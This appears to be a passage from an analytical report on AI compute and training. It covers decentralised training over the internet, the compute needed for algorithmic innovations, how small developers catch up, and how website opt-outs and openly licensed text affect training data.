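SparseLoCo sends about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training. In all these methods, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged update improves the model less reliably than a fresh gradient would.

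### What controlled comparisons found

The original DiLoCo experiments were small. In the main one, a model with 150 million parameters trained normally for 24,000 steps, and then eight workers trained it for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and text reached 15.30, even though it exchanged data at every step. A run with the same compute and eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

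Adding workers soon stopped helping much. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much compute and text but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. This suggests that combining thousands of home computers by this method alone may bring little further improvement.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DiLoCo still works in larger models. The researchers separately tuned ordinary training and DiLoCo, with 30 steps between exchanges, for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above (+) or below (−) that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

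| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. That is true up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that, DiLoCo with four copies of the model stays about 0.3% worse. Their fitted curves imply that four copies would overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, but they still hadn't at 10 billion. The settings for the two largest models were predictions, so better tuning might close the gap.

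DiLoCo's outer step also lowered the loss by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters when there was only one copy of the model, so a company with a single large data centre can benefit from it too. Compared with that single-copy run, scattering the training over four copies raised the loss by about 0.5%.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. From the same results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, a run on 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a centralized run of equal quality. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation from eight workers naive.

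In DiLoCo, every worker still waits for the slowest one at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that wait, so workers never stop. A central program collects one of 24 fragments of the model at a time, gives late workers a short grace period and then goes ahead without them. It gives more weight to workers that have processed more text.

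The Google team then simulated chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. At that scale, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips, compared with 88% for training with eight decoupled workers. At 150,000 chips the gap was smaller, 88% compared with 98%. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same with either method, averaging 69.7 and 69.8 across the text tests. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the results for larger runs depend on the simulation.

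*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) describes a method meant to work without a central program. Each machine exchanges updates with a few randomly chosen others, so changes spread from machine to machine. The method performs about as well as DiLoCo when machines take several steps between exchanges, and much better when some links are slower than others.

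### Models that people trained over the internet

Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis are start-ups that train models on other people's machines. The table compares their main runs with three models that developers trained in ordinary data centres. Each FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

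| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once, approved | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in all, about 17 at once, open to anyone | 67.1% | 80.6% |
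| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Volunteers | – | – |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Thousands of chips | – | – |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Volunteers | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B (Meta) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Data centre | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| K2 (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% |
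| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% |

The test scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran every model through the same tests. The sizes of the Pluralis runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, and the number of chips comes from Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of decentralised training. Covenant-72B's token count is approximate because its network, Templar, can't measure it exactly, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*.

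Covenant-72B is the strongest result. Using 57% of LLaMA-2-70B's compute, it beats both larger data-centre models on MMLU but trails them on HellaSwag. Its developers, Lidin and colleagues, used newer training text than Meta had in 2023 and added instructions, code and mathematics at the end of training. They think data and training recipes explain most of the differences. So a run over the internet can produce a decent model by 2023 standards, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of scattering the machines.

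Consilience shows that a large parameter count does not guarantee good performance. Training it took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but it did worse on both tests, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the run, on the Psyche network, proved that training on scattered machines works at scale, and that the company would now turn to performance.

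All six start-up runs in the table trained over the internet, but not always on home computers. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Pluralis accepts both home computers and rented ones.

Prime Intellect later made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines across the internet generated attempted solutions, and a smaller set of machines used them to update the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that one later evaluation found the result slightly worse than the original model, but adds that scattering the work may not be the cause. INTELLECT-3 came from a larger run of the same kind, but Prime Intellect carried it out centrally.

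0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters with China Mobile in July 2025, over links of one gigabit a second. In March 2026 it began retraining the model in public and promised to release the parameters and test results at the end. A parameter count alone is poor evidence, since a developer can train a huge model on very little text.

### How far the internet runs are behind

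At the end of December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI didn't expect a frontier-sized training run on scattered machines this decade. It thought the methods were probably good enough, but doubted that the organisers could get enough chips. The largest active network, Templar, had about a 300th of the capacity of a frontier data centre. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as a frontier model of the GPT-4 generation needed. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's, about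 $30 billion, could supply 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these examples, Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years, so growth would have to slow down to last for six.

The public runs of 2026 have fallen short of the trend of twentyfold yearly growth. Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At the trend rate, the record would have grown about ninefold by September 2026, to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP starting from Consilience or 5.4 × 10²⁴ starting from the top of Epoch AI's range. Covenant-72B reached only 4.8 × 10²³, and it was already under way when Epoch AI wrote. Pluralis's runs grew about 15-fold in the eight months to May 2026, but from a much lower base, and its September run was a smaller test of new software.

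Records come in jumps, so one large run could restore the trend. Training 0G Labs' model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the trend. Covenant-72B used roughly 800 times less compute than Grok 3, a model from early 2025, so the gap to the 2026 frontier is probably wider than when Epoch AI measured it.

### Bandwidth, memory and trust

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* estimates that internet connections are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needed a link of about 127 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 2 gigabits a second. This is still more than 30 times a typical home's upload speed, although compression reduces the requirement further.

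Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, while INTELLECT-1's trained for 38 minutes and spent about 8 minutes on the exchange. Lidin and colleagues give Covenant-72B's speed limits as 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The 70-second exchange is hard to reconcile with the download limit, because each participant has to download up to 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which takes ten minutes at that speed. The times would fit if each of a participant's eight chips had its own 500-megabit connection, but their combined speed would be far beyond an ordinary home line.

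Memory is a separate problem. Every DiLoCo worker has to hold the whole model, which limits a network of small machines to small models (Fortune, 2025). At two bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, several times what a gaming card can hold, and the optimiser needs further memory.

Pluralis gets around this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Text passes through a chain of machines, and several machines hold each part so the chain still works if one leaves. The machines have to constantly exchange intermediate results, which Pluralis compresses about 100-fold. Larger models suit this method better. If a layer becomes twice as wide, the machines have to send twice as much data but do four times as much computation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis has published token counts for its runs, but there is little evidence about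 the quality of the resulting models, which matters more.

Participants also leave, and some cheat. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early volunteer run that took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken one eight-chip server more than three months. The organisers approved every participant and assumed that everyone's gradients were correct. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run and be paid for useful work, which gave people a reason to fake it.

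Its software therefore tested samples of the updates. It measured the model's loss before and after applying an update, and checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. If it didn't, the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

These precautions use up compute. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round but only 16.9 participants' updates were used, so almost a third of the submissions were wasted. Some of this was deliberate, because the organisers wanted spare participants ready to replace anyone who left. Participation was still lower than planned for part of the run, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

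### Why large companies gain too

A single company can use DiLoCo across its own data centres. Google developed the method, and a company that links its own sites has fast private fibre, similar chips and no need to check for cheating. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances between them. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

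The main reason to train one model across several sites is electricity. A power company may be able to supply one gigawatt to each of ten sites long before it can supply ten gigawatts to one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that scattering still has drawbacks for them.

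Decoupled DiLoCo would also let a company use idle chips. In one Google experiment, extra chips at other locations joined a run temporarily, as they might at night. Increasing the number of workers from 4 to as many as 16 cut training time by 38%. With ordinary training the cut was only 20%, and smaller amounts of borrowed compute slowed training down. In another experiment, two generations of Google's chips trained the same model without the faster chips waiting for the slower ones, and the model scored about as well as it did with waiting.

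Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can copy any method that works. The start-ups also have little money. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of investment in the best-known ones by 2025, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Decentralised projects may have an advantage in data, since hospitals or carmakers could help train a model on private records without handing them over. Reinforcement learning also suits these projects, because machines can generate solutions for a long time while rarely exchanging data.

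Scattered training matters more for a break-up than the volunteer runs suggest. In the earlier calculation, splitting the leading companies' compute among ten owners delayed the largest training run by about 17 months. If the ten owners pooled their chips for that run and lost as much efficiency as Epoch AI's extrapolation implies, they would need about 1.6 times as much compute for the same result. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would delay the run by a little over three months. The owners would have to agree on which model to train and who may use it, and competition law might forbid the agreement, but they wouldn't need a new training method.

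## Experiments and estimates: how much progress can be made with little compute

Ten companies, each with a tenth of OpenAI's chips, could advance the frontier faster than OpenAI alone if they found enough improvements to training methods. That depends on whether researchers can find good methods with few chips, and on how much those methods improve a small model compared with a large one.

### What it took to find today's methods

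Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which wants an international halt enforced partly through limits on compute, so he has reason to hope that such limits work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and worked out how fast the hardware was.

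He then checked how many of the 36 would have fitted under a cap. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine used almost no FLOP because they rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster, and a few training steps were enough to test them. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a training job's memory over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

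The list includes the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The experiments in the original paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each model was trained on a single machine with eight chips. Training Covenant-72B over the internet took about 12,000 times as much compute.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at closed laboratories. But they may also overstate how much compute was needed, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use fewer. Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow the search for methods dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

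However, among the innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware needed roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so a university with a fixed budget falls further behind each year. But a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have 174,000 H100-equivalents, far more than it needs for this kind of research, even if failed experiments used ten times as much compute as published ones.

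### A method that is worth more in a large model

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that reduction came from. They ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of compute with the older component to compute with the newer one is the compute-equivalent gain, so a gain of 2 means that the newer component halves the compute needed.

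Most components had a gain below 2. All the changes together, including the switch from an older kind of network, had a gain of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for three improvements that were not part of these experiments (better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

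They suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger models. To check, they trained a modern Transformer, a Transformer with components from around 2017, and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time), each at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The modern Transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. The exponent was almost the same for the 2017 version (−0.089), but the LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased (−0.067).

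The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because the exponents differ. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

| Transformer's training compute | Extra compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Basis |
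|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 times | Experiment |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 29 times | Experiment |
| Typical of leading models in 2017 | About 77 times | Fitted curves |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023 | About 1,300 times | Extrapolation |

The last figure multiplies a 352-fold gain from the Transformer by a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training text, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. Together they make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. The total gain they reconstructed is 3,360-fold, less than a sixth of the earlier estimate.

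The study extrapolates to tens of thousands of times the compute of its largest run. Widening or narrowing the gap between the exponents by 25% changes the total gain to between 485 and about 36,000. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant tested.

Small developers gained much less over the same decade. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware.

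The earlier estimate of a 10-month delay from a ten-way split assumed that better methods give everyone a threefold gain each year. If 88% of that improvement depends on having more compute, methods that work at any scale give only about a 1.14-fold gain each year, and the estimated delay rises to about 16 months.

### Picking winners from small tests

A laboratory with few chips may also reject a good method because it looks bad in a small model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt performance until models get large. They tested several methods on two versions of a GPT-2-style model. The gains below are compute-equivalent, so a figure under 1 means the method wasted compute.

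| Method | What it does | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Represent the order of the tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | FlashAttention uses the chip's memory better | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of a calculation to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
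| Sparse attention | Lets each token consult only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have dropped the last two methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention. But Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 5 to 7 for sparse attention from published results at larger scale. Multi-query attention made one part of a finished model about 12 times as fast.

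The methods labelled compute-independent don't fit that label well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. But the two sizes are too close together to show much about scale, and some of the figures are inconsistent. In the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, each should therefore have a gain of at least 1.

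Small experiments have misled large laboratories too. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that implied developers should put most of their extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more text. Later studies traced this mistake, which Chinchilla corrected, partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. By 2023, a developer still following the old advice would have wasted almost three-quarters of its compute.

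But a small laboratory can train a method at several small sizes instead of just one, and look at the slope. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight old Nvidia chips and showed a clear difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM. However, they knew in advance which method had won, and most differences in slope are probably smaller and harder to see. They also found that the results depend a lot on careful tuning, which took the field years for the Transformer.

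### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A laboratory short of chips might hire more researchers and have them plan fewer, better experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between people and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. This measures how strongly a laboratory changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory with σ = 2.58 uses six times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0 keeps the same mix. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much of the other the laboratory has.

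One version of the model gives an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily replace compute. Another version, using the same 27 observations, gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero implies that researchers can't replace compute at all.

The two versions measure compute differently. The first counts FLOP. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute could replace researchers. The second counts experiments close to the size of the laboratory's best models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than a researcher's salary. The laboratories still shifted their spending towards these experiments, as they would if researchers were of little use without them.

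The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute, and another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

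Both versions may be right about different kinds of method. Good researchers can make up for missing chips when a method's benefits show up in small models, but a method like sparse attention needs a large test, however good the researchers are. A successor company with a tenth of the chips could run as many experiments as the old company did, at the scale of its own, smaller models. It would have to run fewer only at the scale of the old company's models.

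AI agents may make up a growing share of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models research as using compute both to run experiments and to run the agents. A laboratory that is short of chips therefore doesn't escape the shortage by replacing people with agents. Human labour can also become a bottleneck if agents can do only part of the work.

### Do small budgets catch up?

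Cheaper chips and better methods help everyone who can get them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper. For example, training a model to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets all developers, including the leaders, get a better model for the same budget. More developers therefore reach each capability, but the biggest spenders reach the next one first. The extended 2023 version adds that leaders widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods to themselves.

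They allow for one exception, which is a task where performance has a ceiling. The leaders eventually can't improve much further, so the others catch up. This happened with reading handwritten digits, where many programs have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general approach such a ceiling, because loss can't fall below a fixed floor. They imagine a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year and a leader that starts from the same budget but multiplies it by 3.57 annually. Each year, hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute then grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years, the difference in loss is

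1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the small developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 (peak) |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The last row can't happen, because the leader would be spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year. But the gap has more than halved by year ten, when the leader's budget is still a plausible $340 million.

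The model's weak assumption is that better methods help the small developer as much as the leader. The later experiments with LSTMs, which share a lead author with this model, suggest that they help the small developer less. If the small developer's methods improved only 20-fold in a decade, the gap would peak at 0.41 and would still be 0.30 after ten years. This case is pessimistic because the 20-fold estimate is for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and $1,000 buys a much larger run.

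In their own data, the best scores among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use came close to the best scores overall. But among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best scores overall seemed to stay the same or grow.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) concede in a sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that the answer depends on the metric. They prove that the gap always closes in the long run if the metric has an upper limit, as a percentage score does. If the metric has no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

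A small example shows both results at once. Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake ruins it. At first the leader makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and the follower in 0.2%. Later the rates fall to 0.01% and 0.04%.

| | Leader, first | Follower, first | Leader, later | Follower, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a task of 10 steps | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 693 steps | 346 steps | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps |

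The follower has nearly caught up on short tasks, but the length of task it can complete, which is roughly what METR's time horizon measures, has gone from half the leader's to a quarter. The cheap model will soon be good enough for a customer who wants short answers checked by a person, but not for a laboratory that wants an agent to work alone for a week. Even halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute by Fogelson and colleagues' estimate, and about 50 times with the corrected Chinchilla constants.

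So far, results from 2026 fit the account by Pilz and colleagues better than the prediction of convergence. Open-weight models have stayed four months behind the leaders, so capabilities spread quickly but the leaders keep their lead. At METR's long-run doubling time, a four-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about 1.5 times as long as that of open-weight models, and the difference in hours keeps growing. But this isn't a fair test of the $1,000 developer, because open-weight developers such as Z.ai spend vastly more.

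Covenant-72B comes somewhat closer to testing whether small developers get the full benefit of progress in methods. If methods had improved 2.8-fold a year for everyone, matching a 2023 model such as LLaMA-2-70B two years later would have taken about 13% of the original compute, but Covenant-72B used 57%. Part of the shortfall is due to compute wasted by training over the internet, but the result gives little support to the idea that small developers benefit fully.

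### Who gains from a cheap discovery

The first experiments with the Transformer needed eight chips, but companies with thousands of chips benefited most from it. This pattern favours having many groups search for methods and a few very large companies use them, provided the groups publish what they find.

A break-up gives up some of the payoff in exchange for a wider search. Suppose ten successors share all their results and together find new methods at 3.2 times the old company's rate, as in the earlier race model when returns diminish (t = 0.5). If methods work equally well at every scale and had been tripling the effect of each FLOP every year, the faster search makes up for the smaller training runs in about a year. If only 12% of the improvement works at every scale, this takes about eight years. It could take less time if the successors also find an advance as important as the Transformer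 sooner, which they might.

Wider access avoids this trade-off, but newcomers need enough compute to take part. A grant of eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the older innovations on Barnett's list. If the trend in his data holds, it would be enough for few future innovations, while a shared public cluster of a few thousand chips could support many of them.

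## Studies of training data: what restriction and sharing do to models

A university with a few thousand chips also needs training data. Any number of developers can use the same dataset, but its owner can refuse access, charge for it or keep the data secret.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | How another developer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Millions of site owners, with copies at Common Crawl, a non-profit archive | Copy the sites or download the archive |
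| Archives of newspapers, journals and books | Publishers | Pay for a licence |
| Users' conversations with AI products | The companies that run the products | Attract users or buy logs |
| Answers from stronger models | The leading laboratories | Ask the model, often against its owner's terms |

Using conversations as training data favours companies that already have many users, though outsiders can still get some of these conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. The value of this data is hard to judge from outside the companies, and most training-data research concerns the web.

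### How much of the web refuses AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages each named crawler should not visit. The file is only a request, and a crawler's developer can ignore it.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked about 14,000 source sites for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three popular collections of training text. They used archived copies of each site to track its robots.txt file from 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site fully blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive.

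About 1% of the tokens in the three collections were restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7% by April 2024. On the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. It rose most on the largest news sites, from 3% to nearly 45% of their text. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that site owners could block, so some of it may come from owners who already objected and could now block them.

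Website owners treat crawlers very differently. Among C4's largest sites, those that refused OpenAI's crawler held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 1% for Google's search crawler. Refusing Common Crawl hurts small developers, who often rely on its archive because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. Companies that copied a site before its owner objected still have the copy.

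*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that obeying the opt-outs websites had in place in January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This is consistent with the forecast by Longpre and colleagues that the restricted share would rise by another two to four percentage points by April 2025, although the collections differ. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found about 353,000 robots.txt files that mentioned Common Crawl's crawler among the sites behind CommonPool, a collection of captioned images taken from Common Crawl. This may be because many owners changed their minds after the crawler had copied their pages.

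A rough calculation shows how much sooner such losses could leave frontier developers short of text. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters about constant, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. A stock of text that is 8% smaller then runs out five to six weeks earlier. Many sites also forbid crawling in their terms of service, though most crawlers ignore those terms. These sites hold 45% of C4, and losing the same share of the stock would bring the shortage forward by about nine months. The calculation assumes all text is equally useful, which it isn't.

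### What models lose when sites opt out

Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other used only text from sites that didn't refuse AI crawlers. They trained a third model that also left out text from 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
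|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that refuse | 42.8 |
| Without sites that refuse or the listed news publishers | 42.6 |

The restricted model's small advantage comes from a single test, Winogrande, which measures whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Without it, the unrestricted model leads by 0.3 points. Neither difference means much, partly because models this small do little better than guessing on some of the tests. For example, both scored about 20% on a test with five possible answers. A real loss in performance might show up only in larger models.

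News is also hard to remove, because other sites republish it. After filtering, documents that shared a long passage with the New York Times site were still about three-quarters as common as before. The filtered model answered 27.5% of questions about the newspaper's articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model.

Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted data and trained it on 100 billion more, both with and without data from medical sites that refuse crawlers. Including those sites raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test based on biomedical papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. A much shorter version of the experiment showed no consistent gain. Adding the restricted news sites or the mathematics and science sites didn't clearly help either. The filtered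 model also did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to mislead it.

These results suggest that the refusals of early 2025 harmed a general model very little. They also suggest that a refusal would do the most harm in fields where a few publishers hold most of the good text and other sources seldom repeat it.

### Training only on text that owners have released

A stricter rule would let developers use only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has released under an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. They trained two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared them with models trained on ordinary web text. HumanEval, in the table, is a programming test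 that gives a model ten attempts at each problem.

| Model | Openly licensed text only | Tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma-1T | Yes | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma-2T | Yes | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
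| DeepSeekLLM | No | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma matches older models of its size on average because of its strength in programming. Without the two programming tests, LLaMA 7B averages 59.9 and Comma-1T 58.9. Comma is weakest on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which is scarce in their collection.

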